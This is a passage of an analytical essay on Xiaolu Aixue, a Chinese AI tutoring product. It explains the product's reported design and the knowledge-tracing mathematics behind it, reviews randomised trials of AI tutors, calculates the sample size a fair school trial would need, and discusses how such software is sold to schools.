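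Teachers at the Zhejiang primary school had to do a lot of work to prepare all the AI materials and interactive scenes in advance. One of them, Zheng Ni (郑妮), had to rewrite her instructions repeatedly to get a usable short video about eyesight, and later largely gave up making videos, partly because of the cost. Liu also describes a program that collects answers in maths lessons and immediately counts how many pupils were right, which spares the teacher a tedious job. Xiaolu Aixue comes with ready-made lessons, which makes it more like the maths program than Zheng's videos, so her experience is only weak evidence against it.

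Saving time is not enough either, because the school has to use that time for something other than more exam practice. Ren's account gives little reason to expect this, since his pupils' days are already full and parents push schools back towards drilling whenever marks slip. Zhu's school did it without relying on AI. Zhu sits in on at least 200 lessons a year to make class time more efficient, and gives the time saved to sport. This worked because Zhu, as head, had decided beforehand what the time was for. A school that buys efficiency from Chen would still need a head who makes that decision.

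The reply also doesn't cover everything Yinhe Zhixue sells. Xinglu Aixue, its brand for homes and private study rooms, which Chen's essay leaves out, has no schoolteacher whose time it could free. Someone in the industry told Tech Planet that it combines a device and courses with one human study guide, and drops the school version's features for interacting with classmates. A child who uses it therefore gets the knowledge part with less of the human contact that Chen says matters most.

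## How Xiaolu Aixue is said to work

According to its maker, Xiaolu Aixue has two main parts. A language model talks with the pupil about the lesson, and a separate program uses the pupil's answers to estimate what they know and suggest the next task. The teacher sets the work beforehand and follows the results on a screen.

Nearly all the public detail comes from the company. Two promotional buyer's guides from November 2026 describe the product step by step, the one on 千龙网 and another that ITBear published four days before Chen's essay. TechNode sounds more detached, but its one-sentence description cites the company's product page alongside DoNews. The features described here are therefore the company's claims, although anyone can check the public mathematics behind the methods it names.

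### One lesson

Suppose a junior high class is learning to solve quadratic equations by factorising. According to the company, the teacher picks the study tasks and exercises before the lesson, decides how much class time they get and what counts as finishing, and publishes the course. She can set work for the whole class or for single pupils, and choose it by textbook chapter or by "knowledge point" (知识点), one of the small units into which Chinese teachers divide a subject.

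The pupil first reads the lesson's purpose and tasks. An AI planner then puts the tasks in order and suggests a pace and a goal for the day, within the goals, tasks and limits the teacher has set.

That restriction matters when a pupil's difficulty comes from earlier material. Suppose the program's diagnosis is that a pupil can't factorise because he never learned to multiply out brackets. It would make sense for him to go back a year, but the teacher has set factorising for today. Neither guide explains what happens then. If the teacher's limits always take precedence, the software mostly adjusts pace and practice within a lesson and doesn't change the class's route through the syllabus.

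The pupil then takes the AI lesson in guided mode (跟随学, "follow along") or free mode (自由学). Judging by the names, the lesson sets the order in guided mode, and the pupil chooses it in free mode. The pupil can pause, replay or skip parts. A short test follows each small task, and a pupil who fails it gets further explanation or, if necessary, help from the teacher.

A learner with a question can tap one that the program suggests or write his own. According to ITBear, he can first say what he already understands and exactly where he is stuck, then keep asking questions. Afterwards he does an exercise or explains the idea in his own words. This requirement is sensible because a clear explanation can easily make a reader think he has understood more than he has. Neither guide makes clear how the program judges a spoken or written explanation.

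Practice sets are arranged like the levels of a game, from basic questions through standard types to harder ones. For each mistake, pupils redo the original question and then try a similar one, which is the better check because they may remember the answer to the original. They also give a "Feynman-style" summary (after the physicist Richard Feynman), explaining the topic plainly enough to expose the gaps in their own understanding.

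The company has described this lesson in at least three ways. 千龙网 describes four classroom stages and a five-step study loop, while ITBear describes a seven-step lesson. They correspond roughly as follows.

| What happens | Four stages | Five-step loop | Seven-step lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher chooses tasks and exercises | | | Step 1 |
| Pupil learns the goal | 导 (set the task) | Step 1 | Step 2 |
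| Pupil studies and takes short tests | 学 (study) | Step 2 | Step 3 |
| Pupil asks about doubts | 问 (ask) | | |
| Pupil recalls and connects the main ideas | | | Step 4 |
| Pupil practises in graded sets | 验 (check) | Step 3 | Step 5 |
| Pupil corrects mistakes | 验 (check) | Step 4 | Step 7 |
| Pupil sums up and reflects | 验 (check) | Step 5 | Step 6 |

The four stages run through the whole lesson, and pupils can be at different stages at the same time. The two longer versions end differently. In the loop, pupils correct their mistakes before summing up, but in the seven-step lesson they correct them last, perhaps because some corrections continue into homework. The loop's order seems better for learning, because pupils who sum up first may repeat mistakes they have not yet corrected.

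### What the teacher sees

During the lesson, the teacher's screen shows the class's progress, the time pupils have spent, the tasks they have finished, the problems they share and where individuals are stuck. A separate assistant program lists overdue work, topics pupils are weak on and pupils working at an unusual pace. It also picks out signs of effort that the teacher might praise.

The company recommends explaining shared problems to the whole class and dealing with individual ones through reminders, extra work or personal help. In the quadratics class, if 30 of 50 pupils have made the same sign error, the teacher stops the class and goes over signs. If four pupils are stuck on multiplying out brackets, she sits down with those four. With paper exercises, she would have to mark all 50 scripts to find these problems, probably after the lesson ended.

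新浪浙江's *一台 AI 平板进校后，学校真正要核算的是三笔账* (2026), a commercial notice for schools from June that uses Xiaolu Aixue as its example, gives a slightly different list of what teachers need to see: completion, accuracy, shared mistakes and a record of pupils' questions. The November guides don't mention accuracy or the question record on the teacher's screen. Accuracy is almost certainly there, since the program could not find shared mistakes without it. The question record is less certain, which is a pity, because a pupil's questions may explain the confusion behind his wrong answers.

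The same notice suggests asking any supplier whether teachers must enter data twice, whether the school can track repeat practice on questions students got wrong, and who will train the staff. It does not answer these questions for Xiaolu Aixue.

The product covers the main junior and senior high subjects, though a school has to check that its textbook editions and existing devices will work with it. In early November 2026, the feature that sorts pupils into ability tiers existed only for senior high maths. The company says schools should revise the tiers as pupils progress.

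### Doubao as the tutor

The conversational half runs on Doubao, a large language model licensed from ByteDance. Licensing the model spares Yinhe Zhixue, a young company, the cost of training its own, but makes it dependent on ByteDance, which has its own learning app, Doubao Aixue (豆包爱学), described in a September DoNews column.

The company says its version of Doubao has been deeply tuned for education. Tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which here might be worked solutions or a tutor's good replies to a confused pupil. Neither guide names the version of Doubao, identifies the examples or makes clear who did the tuning.

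One purpose is Socratic questioning, in which the tutor uses questions to lead the pupil to the answer instead of simply giving it. Suppose a pupil is solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and factorises the left side as (x + 2)(x + 3). A Socratic tutor would ask him to multiply the brackets back out. He gets x² + 5x + 6 and sees that the middle sign is wrong. The tutor then asks which two numbers multiply to 6 and add to −5. The pupil finds −2 and −3, so the factors are (x − 2)(x − 3) and x is 2 or 3.

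This is harder for a model than solving the equation. It has to identify the pupil's mistake, find a question that exposes it and withhold the answer even when the pupil asks for it outright. It also has to detect when further questions won't help, because a pupil can't supply a definition he has never met. The recorded explanations in the AI lesson presumably cover that case.

千龙网 also reports that the model works through problems in explicit steps (解题思维链) and has a long-term memory. The explicit steps help because a tutor needs a correct solution to compare with the pupil's. With the memory, the tutor could in principle recall last week's sign error when a pupil makes it again. Neither guide reports how often the tutor makes a mistake or gives the answer away too early.

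### Knowledge tracing

The other half is the company's own "intelligent learning engine" (智能学习引擎). According to 千龙网, it combines deep knowledge tracing, ability assessment, cognitive diagnosis and knowledge space theory. The company did not invent any of these methods, which are all established in the research literature. The list gives little idea of how the engine uses them, but it does show what kind of estimate the engine is meant to produce.

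Knowledge tracing builds a model of what a learner knows from his or her history of answers, as Zhao, Meng and Xu (2024) explain in a review of the field. Albert Corbett and John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon University introduced the classic version in the 1990s, for software that taught students to program. It is now known as Bayesian knowledge tracing. For each skill, it assumes that a pupil either has mastered it or has not, and it uses four numbers:

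- the chance that the pupil has already mastered the skill, say 0.40;
- the slip rate, the chance that a pupil who has mastered it still answers wrongly, say 0.10;
- the guess rate, the chance that a pupil who hasn't mastered it answers correctly, say 0.20;
- the learning rate, the chance that a pupil who hasn't mastered it does so after one more question, say 0.10.

A correct answer can come about in two ways. The pupil may know the skill and not slip, which has a chance of 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. Or he may not know it and guess right, which has a chance of 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. The new estimate is the share of the total that comes from knowing:

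0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75

The program then adds a tenth of the remaining 0.25 to account for the chance that he learned something from the question, which brings the estimate to 0.775.

A wrong answer can come from a slip (0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04) or from not knowing the material (0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48). The estimate falls to 0.04 / 0.52, or about 0.08, and the allowance for learning then raises it to about 0.17.

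A correct answer to the first question therefore raises the estimate from 0.40 to 0.775, and a wrong answer lowers it to 0.17. A second correct answer in a row would raise it to about 0.945, and a third to about 0.99. Corbett and Anderson let a student move on at 0.95, so with these numbers a student needs three correct answers in a row.

The simple version treats each skill separately, so a pupil's success at factorising doesn't change its estimate of whether they can multiply out brackets. It also assumes that pupils never forget, which is a limitation when schools use the product to prepare them for an exam three years away.

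Deep knowledge tracing, which Chris Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces the four numbers with a neural network. The network uses a pupil's whole sequence of questions and answers to predict how likely the pupil is to answer each possible next question correctly. It learns from many pupils' records which skills go together and how much weight to give older answers.

The first results looked like a huge improvement. But in 2016 Mohammad Khajah, Robert Lindsey and Michael Mozer extended the Bayesian method to account for factors such as forgetting and differences in ability, and it then predicted about as well as the deep network. So a method that the company lists as "deep" does not necessarily give better estimates.

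Estimates from deep models are usually harder to explain. Suo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in another review that these models predict well but generally lack the interpretability teachers and learners need to understand how a model reached its conclusion. In 2018 Chun-Kit Yeung and Dit-Yan Yeung described a deep model whose estimate of a pupil's skill could fall after the pupil correctly answered a question on it. A teacher who saw this would have good reason to distrust the model's other estimates.

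### Cognitive diagnosis and knowledge spaces

Cognitive diagnosis also works from answers, but it usually aims to find a pupil's strengths and weaknesses at one time. In the lecture slides *认知诊断前沿探索* (2024), Zhou Jinjie (周瑾洁) of the Beijing Institute of Technology distinguishes diagnosis, which analyses behaviour over a given period, from knowledge tracing, which follows changes as they happen. Suo and colleagues, however, class knowledge tracing as one kind of cognitive diagnosis, so two of the items on the company's list overlap, at least in some researchers' usage.

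A diagnosis starts with a table showing which skills each question requires. Say the first question requires a pupil to solve a linear equation, the second to read a graph, and the third to do both. A pupil gets the first right and the other two wrong. The four possible profiles are that he can do neither, only solve the equation, only read the graph, or both. In a common model that Brian Junker and Klaas Sijtsma described in 2001, a pupil should answer a question correctly if he has every skill it requires, apart from slips and lucky guesses.

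With the same slip and guess rates as before, and all four profiles equally likely at the start, the calculation is short:

| Profile | Chance of these three answers | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.128 | 18% |
| Equations only | 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.576 | 79% |
| Graphs only | 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.016 | 2% |
| Both | 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.009 | 1% |

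The pupil very probably needs help with graphs. A plain mark of one out of three would not have shown that.

Knowledge space theory, which Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne set out in 1985, adds the order in which people learn things. They defined a pupil's knowledge state as the set of problems the pupil can solve, and pointed out that many imaginable sets never occur because some problems depend on others.

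Three of the skills in the quadratics lesson are multiplying out brackets, factorising, and solving an equation by factorising. If a pupil could have any combination of these skills, there would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. If pupils must learn them in that order, only four are possible: none, the first, the first two, or all three. The model then has no state for a pupil who can solve the equation but can't factorise.

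This order determines the next task. A pupil with no skills starts on brackets, one who knows brackets moves on to factorising, and one who knows both learns to solve equations. The order also shortens the test, because the program can start with factorising. If the pupil succeeds, it can treat brackets as known and test only equations. If the pupil fails, it can skip equations and test brackets. Two questions are enough to place a pupil who neither slips nor guesses.

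The skills in a real subject rarely form a single chain. If two skills are both needed for a third but don't depend on each other, five of the eight combinations of mastered skills are possible, and a beginner could start with either of the first two. The theory rules out starting with the third, but a planner or teacher has to choose between the other two.

The methods could work together. A short diagnosis might place a new pupil, tracing might update the estimates after every answer, and the knowledge space might rule out tasks the pupil isn't ready for. This is a plausible reading of the company's list, but neither guide describes how the methods are combined or explains which one decides if they conflict.

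### Could the language model do the estimating?

Even in a product that already includes Doubao, a separate, specialised engine costs less to run after every answer from every pupil. It may also predict those answers better. In 2024 Seyed Parsa Neshaei and colleagues gave language models pupils' past answers and asked them to predict the next ones. Models that the team had tuned for the task did about as well as standard Bayesian knowledge tracing, but not as well as the best specialised methods. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the result may be a poor guide to what a 2026 model could do.

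In conversation, a pupil who writes "I added the numbers and forgot they had to multiply to 6" gives far more information than a wrong answer would, but ordinary knowledge tracing can't process it. Alexander Scarlatos, Ryan Baker and Andrew Lan found, also in 2024, that a method built on a language model was better than existing knowledge tracing at predicting whether pupils would reply correctly in conversations with a tutor.

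Language models may also help when there are few answers to analyze, because they can at least use the text of a new question, which a purely statistical model represents only as a number. *LLM-Driven Cognitive Diagnosis with SOLO Taxonomy* (Dong, Chen and Wu, 2025) notes that conventional diagnosis often struggles with learners it has little data on, and proposes adding a language model to existing diagnosis models. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Cross-Domain Diagnosticians in Cognitive Diagnosis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related "cold-start" problem, in which a new diagnostic system has too little data.

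This research supports the company's decision to combine the two kinds of software. How much Xiaolu Aixue gains from the combination depends on whether the engine uses the conversations in its estimates. If a pupil describes his misunderstanding to Doubao but the engine receives only his later wrong answer, its estimates leave out the product's best evidence.

### How the estimates go wrong

The calculation already allows for guessing, but it needs the right guess rate. On a true-or-false question the guess rate is 0.50, so a correct answer should raise the estimate from 0.40 to about 0.59. A program that still used 0.20 would raise it to 0.775.

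Copied answers distort the estimate more, because the method doesn't account for copying. A pupil who knows nothing about factorising and copies three correct answers from a neighbour ends up with an estimate of about 0.99, and the program moves him on. His teacher might notice on her screen that the lesson was unusually quick. Similarly, if the AI tutor, Doubao, has just led a pupil through a question, his correct answer partly reflects its help, and neither guide explains whether the engine gives such answers less weight.

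How a school uses the product can make both problems worse. At the Henan school with the quota of 60 questions a month, a pupil who is 30 short on the last evening has a strong incentive to guess or copy.

Sixty questions is not much data either. Spread over 20 knowledge points, they come to three each, which is the minimum for mastery in the example above, and only if every answer is right. Deep models need far more data, although much of it can come from other pupils. *一种元学习增强的早期知识追踪建模方法 MetaKT* (王, 苏 and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard it is to train a deep model when pupils have only just started answering. It proposes training the model on related tasks first, then adjusting it with the small amount of data from the new task. Across seven public datasets, this improved one well-known deep model in 27 of 35 tests and another in 33 of 35. The method partly makes up for the shortage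 of early data, and Yinhe Zhixue could use something similar if it has enough records from other schools. But estimates from a new pupil's first few weeks still deserve caution.

Wrongly tagged questions cause errors that more answers won't necessarily fix. For example, the company might tag a word problem about the area of a garden as factorising. A pupil who misreads the text would set up the wrong equation and answer incorrectly. The program would then cut its estimate of his factorising skill from 0.40 to 0.17, though his mistake came before any factorising. In the chain of three skills, the lower estimate can hold him back from equations he is ready to learn. The risk grows with the size of the question bank, and a product that covers most secondary subjects in several textbook editions needs a very large one.

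The company's rule that teachers should not judge a pupil on a single result is a reasonable protection against all this. It works better for a teacher who knows the class well than for one with 50 pupils and no time to question what the screen shows.

The size of these errors in Xiaolu Aixue is unknown. The product data listed by 千龙网 includes more than 50 intellectual property rights, AI output on the scale of a trillion tokens (word fragments) a year, and a research and teaching network of over 1,000 people. None of these figures measures how accurate the estimates are. The guide also mentions that the company's chief scientist, Deng Shujun (邓澍军), presented the technology at a national conference, but reports no results from the talk.

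Researchers usually judge such models by AUC, the measure 王 and colleagues used. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A teacher would need more than a good AUC, because a model can rank pupils correctly while overestimating all of them.

A school could test for that itself during a trial by saving the program's predictions before an ordinary closed-book test, then checking the questions that the program had given a pupil a 75 percent chance of answering correctly. About three-quarters of the answers should be right. If only half are, the program is overestimating what pupils know, and the teacher's screen will leave out some who need help.

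## What the evidence says about AI tutors in schools

Nobody outside the company appears to have published a study of whether pupils learn more with Xiaolu Aixue. The public evidence consists mostly of promotional accounts from schools that use it. Other AI tutors have been studied much more rigorously. The results of three randomised trials from 2026 ranged from a moderate gain to a sizeable loss.

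### Two school reports

The fullest account concerns the two classes at Xinhua No. 1 High School in Hunan. According to 中华网, after a term the teachers had worked out which tasks to give the software and how much of its content to use in a lesson. A class teacher watched for pupils who had stopped at one screen. Some pupils who had never dared to raise a hand sent in their opinions by tablet.

These benefits are believable, but they are not learning gains. Pupils learn something in any term of teaching, so to show a gain the school would need marks from similar classes that did not use the software. The guide includes no such marks. It also calls the class 实验班, which can mean either a class in an experiment or a selective class for strong pupils, who might have done well anyway.

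The second report describes an open lesson, taught for others to observe, at a Beijing school affiliated to Capital Normal University. A final-year junior high class revised 19 literary allusions from classical poetry in one period instead of the usual two or three. In the first 15 minutes, pupils studied the allusions in the software and took a test on them, which allows less than 50 seconds per allusion. The teacher saw their mistakes and spent the rest of the period on discussion and explanation.

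That saving would be impressive if the pupils remembered as much as they do after three periods, but the guide reports no later test and no comparison class that took the same test after the slower version. A test a few minutes after studying mostly measures short-term recall. People usually remember material longer when they spread revision over several days, so pupils might well remember more a month after the slower version. Teachers also tend to prepare open lessons with unusual care, and the guide itself advises schools to look for everyday use, not just demonstrations.

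The pilot it recommends would not settle the question either. It would run for about four weeks in two or three classes, preferably with willing teachers, and the school would then check how often teachers used the system, how many tasks pupils finished and how many mistakes they corrected. These figures could all be excellent without pupils learning any more than they would in ordinary lessons. 千龙网 names 12 schools that use the product, including one in Guizhou that went from three classes to its whole final year. That school was presumably satisfied, but the article reports no pupils' marks from any of the 12.

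The closest independent evidence from China concerns chatbots that pupils use on their own. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports on a study of more than 26,000 secondary pupils in one county in central China. About 80 percent used generative AI, and Doubao was among the most popular tools. AI use was associated with an 18 percent rise in homework scores and a drop in homework time from 64 minutes to 45, but the same pupils' monthly exam scores fell by 20 percent within six months.

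The pupils chose whether to use AI, so part of the gap may come from other differences between those who did and those who didn't. Getting a chatbot to do homework is also very different from working through a lesson that a teacher has set. The study is a good reason not to assume that Doubao helps pupils learn, but it doesn't test the way Xiaolu Aixue uses Doubao.

### Three randomised trials

Researchers usually report the results of such trials in standard deviations. They divide the difference between the groups' average scores by the spread of scores, which lets them compare results from different tests. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

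Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini, Google's AI model, in two of their four weekly maths periods. They used its Guided Learning mode, which mostly asks leading questions. The teacher introduced the topic and supplied the first prompts. Pupils then worked in pairs, one typing and the other taking notes, before the whole class discussed what they had learned. The other classes had ordinary lessons.

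The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be tiny or very large. Stronger pupils benefited most. The fitted results imply a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average, but only about 0.06 for one who started the same distance below. Year 8 gained about 0.35, while year 7 did slightly worse than its comparison classes. Google has an interest in the result, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. The trial had no delayed test, so it did not measure whether the gains lasted.

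The Tennessee trial lasted much longer. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 middle schools over two school years. All the pupils had been behind in maths and had daily remedial sessions in small groups. Year groups within each school were randomly assigned either to use Khan Academy, an online practice site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, or to continue their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software.

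Pupils with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and about 0.08 in the second year. Earlier research on Khan Academy without AI predicts much the same gain from the same hours of practice. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the site's founder, stresses a higher estimate of 0.14 for a full year of active participation. That figure is reasonable to consider because the lower ones include pupils who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions, but it is too high if those pupils kept some benefit after they left.

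Chat records show that 96 percent of pupils messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil did so in only 17 percent of practice sessions that included a mistake. About 39 percent of messages were bare answers to the tutor's questions, and only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but this had no detectable effect on how often pupils used it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was ready for a keen student who wanted a good tutor, but that most students didn't use it that way.

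In the third trial, at the University of Maryland, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors (*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*). They randomly assigned 15 of the instructors to add an AI assistant to their courses (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant, and students participated much less in online course activities. A conference version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports a drop of 0.29 standard deviations across all the courses, with weaker statistical evidence.

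These are large losses for a tool that hardly anyone used. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of the students with access ever opened it, and that about 40 percent of those had a single session. If the assistant harmed only its users, an average loss of 0.29 would mean that each of them lost

0.29 / 0.15 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations

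That would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3 percent, which is not believable. Perhaps the offer of an official AI tool changed the habits of students who never opened it, for instance by making them more comfortable with other chatbots. Or the two groups of instructors may have taught and marked differently. The second explanation seems more likely, since each group had only 15 instructors and grades depend partly on who awards them.

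The Maryland assistant also did little tutoring. By default it gave direct answers, and only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards an answer instead. An earlier experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, which Oreopoulos and Low summarise, suggests that this difference matters. High school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams taken without it. Students whose version only gave guidance did not do worse.

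University students can benefit from AI tools when instructors plan how the tools are used. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors built tools for their own courses. Some tools withheld final answers, and one kind of pre-class quiz made students explain their reasoning before moving on.

### Why the results differ

The trials differed in almost everything except the use of a language model.

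| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | Maths classes, years 7–8 | Pupils behind in maths, years 6–8 | Undergraduates in many subjects |
| Place of the AI | Main activity in half of maths lessons | Optional help during supervised practice | Optional help on the course website |
| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Usual remedial work, often with software | Same or similar courses without the assistant |
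| Amount of use | About 15 hours on average | About 30 minutes of practice a week, little of it with the tutor | About 15% of students ever opened it |
| Measure | Maths test based on the syllabus | Broad standardised maths test | Final course grade |
| Result (standard deviations) | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.29 to −0.37 |

The most plausible reason for the gap between the two school trials is who started the conversation. In Sierra Leone the teacher started it, and talking to Gemini was the task. In Tennessee, pupils had to notice they were stuck, decide to ask and work out how to phrase the question. Habits also improved in Sierra Leone, where attempts to get a solution fell from about a quarter of exchanges in the first week to about 1 percent by late November.

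A companion experiment in the same Tennessee district had similar results. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues found that an AI tutor's value depended on a structure that helped pupils learn from their mistakes. They also tested a rule that pupils must get three answers in a row right. More pupils managed this under the rule, but the rule alone did not improve scores on a delayed test. This raises doubts about any product that treats a run of correct answers as mastery, as standard knowledge tracing can.

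The results also depend on what the comparison groups had. Sierra Leone is short of qualified teachers, so an AI tutor had more to add there. In Tennessee, many of the comparison pupils were also using software. The Sierra Leone result doesn't isolate the effect of the AI, because the Gemini classes also got tablets or computers, pair work and specially prepared lessons, and no class had all of these without Gemini.

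The tests probably widened the gap further. Half of the questions in Sierra Leone covered topics the classes had studied during the trial, and a test close to recent lessons usually shows larger gains than a broad one. Chance may account for some of the rest, because the Sierra Leone confidence interval includes the Tennessee results. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a mean gain of 0.19 across 14 earlier experiments (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), which lies between the Sierra Leone and Tennessee results. In the paper's own experiment, the gain from AI faded with time.

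All three trials used models that are now old. Google's classes began with Gemini 2.5 Pro and switched to Gemini 3.0 Pro near the end, while Maryland's assistant ran on GPT-4o. Current models can explain problems better, so a 2026 trial might find larger gains among pupils who ask for help, but better explanations don't help pupils who never ask.

### The closest match to a Chinese classroom

Of the three, the Sierra Leone trial is most like the way schools use Xiaolu Aixue. A teacher sets the topic for a whole class, pupils work on school devices during the lesson, and the teacher brings them together to discuss it. The open lesson in Beijing followed almost the same order.

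The Sierra Leone trial differs from the Chinese case in several ways, most of which suggest a smaller gain in China. Chinese secondary pupils generally have qualified subject teachers and already do a lot of practice, so ordinary lessons are harder to improve on. The trial also placed a trained helper in each school to charge the devices and fix problems. It covered only eight weeks of junior secondary maths, while Xiaolu Aixue covers most subjects and many of its customers are senior high schools preparing pupils for an exam up to three years away.

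Xiaolu Aixue also resembles Khanmigo in that pupils mostly decide whether to ask the AI a question. If they behave like the pupils in Tennessee, many will rarely ask, and most of the benefit will come from practice. But Xiaolu Aixue requires pupils to correct mistakes and sum up what they have learned, which may make them think harder than an optional chat window does. Neither the company nor its schools have published data on how often pupils ask questions or what they type, though the company could easily produce it from its records.

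For boarding schools, which 中华网 recommends as customers, an Indian experiment may be a closer guide. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, by Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, covers 83 residential government middle schools in Uttar Pradesh, all with access to Khan Academy. It tested whether more structured support for using Khan Academy would increase practice and learning, and it reports large learning gains. A Chinese boarding school with supervised evening study already has much of that structure. But the gains came from better use of practice software, so they are stronger evidence for supervision than for an AI tutor.

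Teachers' control over the tasks may help too. Barshay describes Goblins, an AI maths tutor that 6,000 middle school pupils in Arizona could use on problems their teachers assigned. Half of the pupils solved at least two problems a week, a high share for educational software, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The study was not randomised, so keener pupils might have scored higher anyway. The level of use is still encouraging for a product in which the teacher sets the work.

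A Chinese school should therefore probably expect a smaller gain than the 0.26 found in Sierra Leone. It also has reason to watch its weaker pupils closely, because weaker pupils in Sierra Leone gained very little. Min Xuefei raised the same worry about her university students.

### How large a fair test would be

Yinhe Zhixue could test whether its product raises marks by 0.2 standard deviations, close to the average effect in the 14 earlier experiments. The simplest test would randomly assign individual pupils to use the software or go without it, then give them all the same exam.

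Even if the software had no effect, the groups' averages would differ a little by chance. With n pupils in each group, the typical size of this difference, called the standard error, is √(2/n) standard deviations, so it shrinks as the groups get larger.

Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of reporting an effect that isn't there, so the difference they observe has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. They also want an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that is real, which adds another 0.84. The true effect must therefore be 2.8 standard errors:

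0.2 = 2.8 × √(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.8² / 0.2² = 392

So the test needs about 400 pupils in each group.

But schools give this kind of software to whole classes. Pupils in one class share a teacher and a timetable, so their marks tend to move together, and 40 pupils from one class provide less information than 40 pupils from 40 different classes. Statisticians measure this with the within-class correlation. A value of 0.15 means that 15 percent of the variation in marks lies between classes and the rest between pupils in the same class. For classes of 40, the number of pupils must grow by a factor of

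1 + (40 − 1) × 0.15 = 6.85

The test then needs 400 × 6.85 = 2,740 pupils in each group. With 40 pupils per class, each group needs 69 classes, or 138 in all.

The correlation of 0.15 is an assumption. The requirement would fall to 30 classes per group at 0.05 and rise to 108 at 0.25. As a rough check, the same method with 0.15 predicts a standard error of about 0.12 for the Sierra Leone trial, which had 24 classes per group and about 30 tested pupils in each class. Google and Fab AI report 0.115. The correlation could be higher in Chinese schools that sort pupils into classes by ability.

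Adjusting for earlier marks can reduce the number of classes a trial needs. If those marks explain half of the variation in final exam scores, both between classes and within them, the trial needs only half as many classes, or about 35 per group. Chinese schools have plenty of earlier marks to use. The Sierra Leone trial also adjusted for earlier scores but was still fairly small. With a standard error of 0.115, it had only about a 40 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 0.2.

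Two pilot classes are nowhere near enough. Suppose Xinhua No. 1 had added two comparison classes and chosen between the four by lot. With 80 pupils on each side, the standard error would be

√(2 × 6.85 / 80) ≈ 0.41

The school could then reliably detect only a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations, roughly six times the 0.2 it is looking for. Even if the software had no effect, a gap of at least 0.2 in either direction would appear by chance about 63 percent of the time. The school might therefore expand its use of an ineffective product or abandon a good one. A four-week pilot can still show whether the tablets work and whether teachers are willing to use them.

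A trial also needs to enrol extra pupils, because some will miss the final test. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 in a randomised trial of an AI tutor for science at GCSE, the exams British pupils usually take at 16. But 929 pupils took the first test and only 644 took the last. At that rate, a trial that assigned pupils individually would have to start with about 580 in each group to finish with 400. Enrolling more pupils would not remove the bias that arises if the pupils who drop out of one group are weaker than those who drop out of the other. In this trial, the comparison group lost 33 percent of its members and the AI group lost 28 percent.

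Yinhe Zhixue could probably run such a trial if its claim of more than 500 schools is roughly right. The trial would need 69 schools to provide two similar classes each. A coin toss in each school would decide which class gets Xiaolu Aixue this year, and the other class would get it next year. Both classes would take the same closed-book exam at the end of the year and another some months later. Someone outside the company would write the questions for both exams.

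## Selling AI lessons to Chinese schools

Yinhe Zhixue sells mainly to schools, whereas Dali Education sold mostly to parents, so different people choose and pay for the product, and different rules apply.

### Parents and schools as customers

Parents who buy tutoring choose the course, pay for it and can see at home whether their child does the work. They stop paying if the course disappoints them.

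According to 千龙网, heads, governors and academic administrators decide on Xiaolu Aixue, while teachers and pupils use it. The product includes a dashboard that shows the head how much teachers and pupils use it, which courses teachers have set and how pupils answer. Teachers don't need the dashboard to teach, but it helps the person who decides whether to renew. A head could be satisfied with these figures even if teachers find the software a nuisance, as some who spoke to Tech Planet did.

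A tutoring company can also use AI to cut its own wage bill. *Examining the State of “AI Teachers”* (Guan, 2025) reports that the tutoring company Yuanfudao raised the maximum number of pupils per class teacher from 150 to 800 after AI took over online feedback. Yinhe Zhixue doesn't pay the teachers in its customers' classrooms, and few schools will employ fewer of them because they bought software. It therefore has to sell better marks or an easier working day for teachers, which are harder to put a price on.

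Public schools pay for software mostly from government money, and private schools mostly from fees. Under national rules from 2019, a school that requires everyone to use an app for teaching may not charge pupils or parents for it. If a school only recommends an app, using it must be voluntary, and the school may not link its use to marks.

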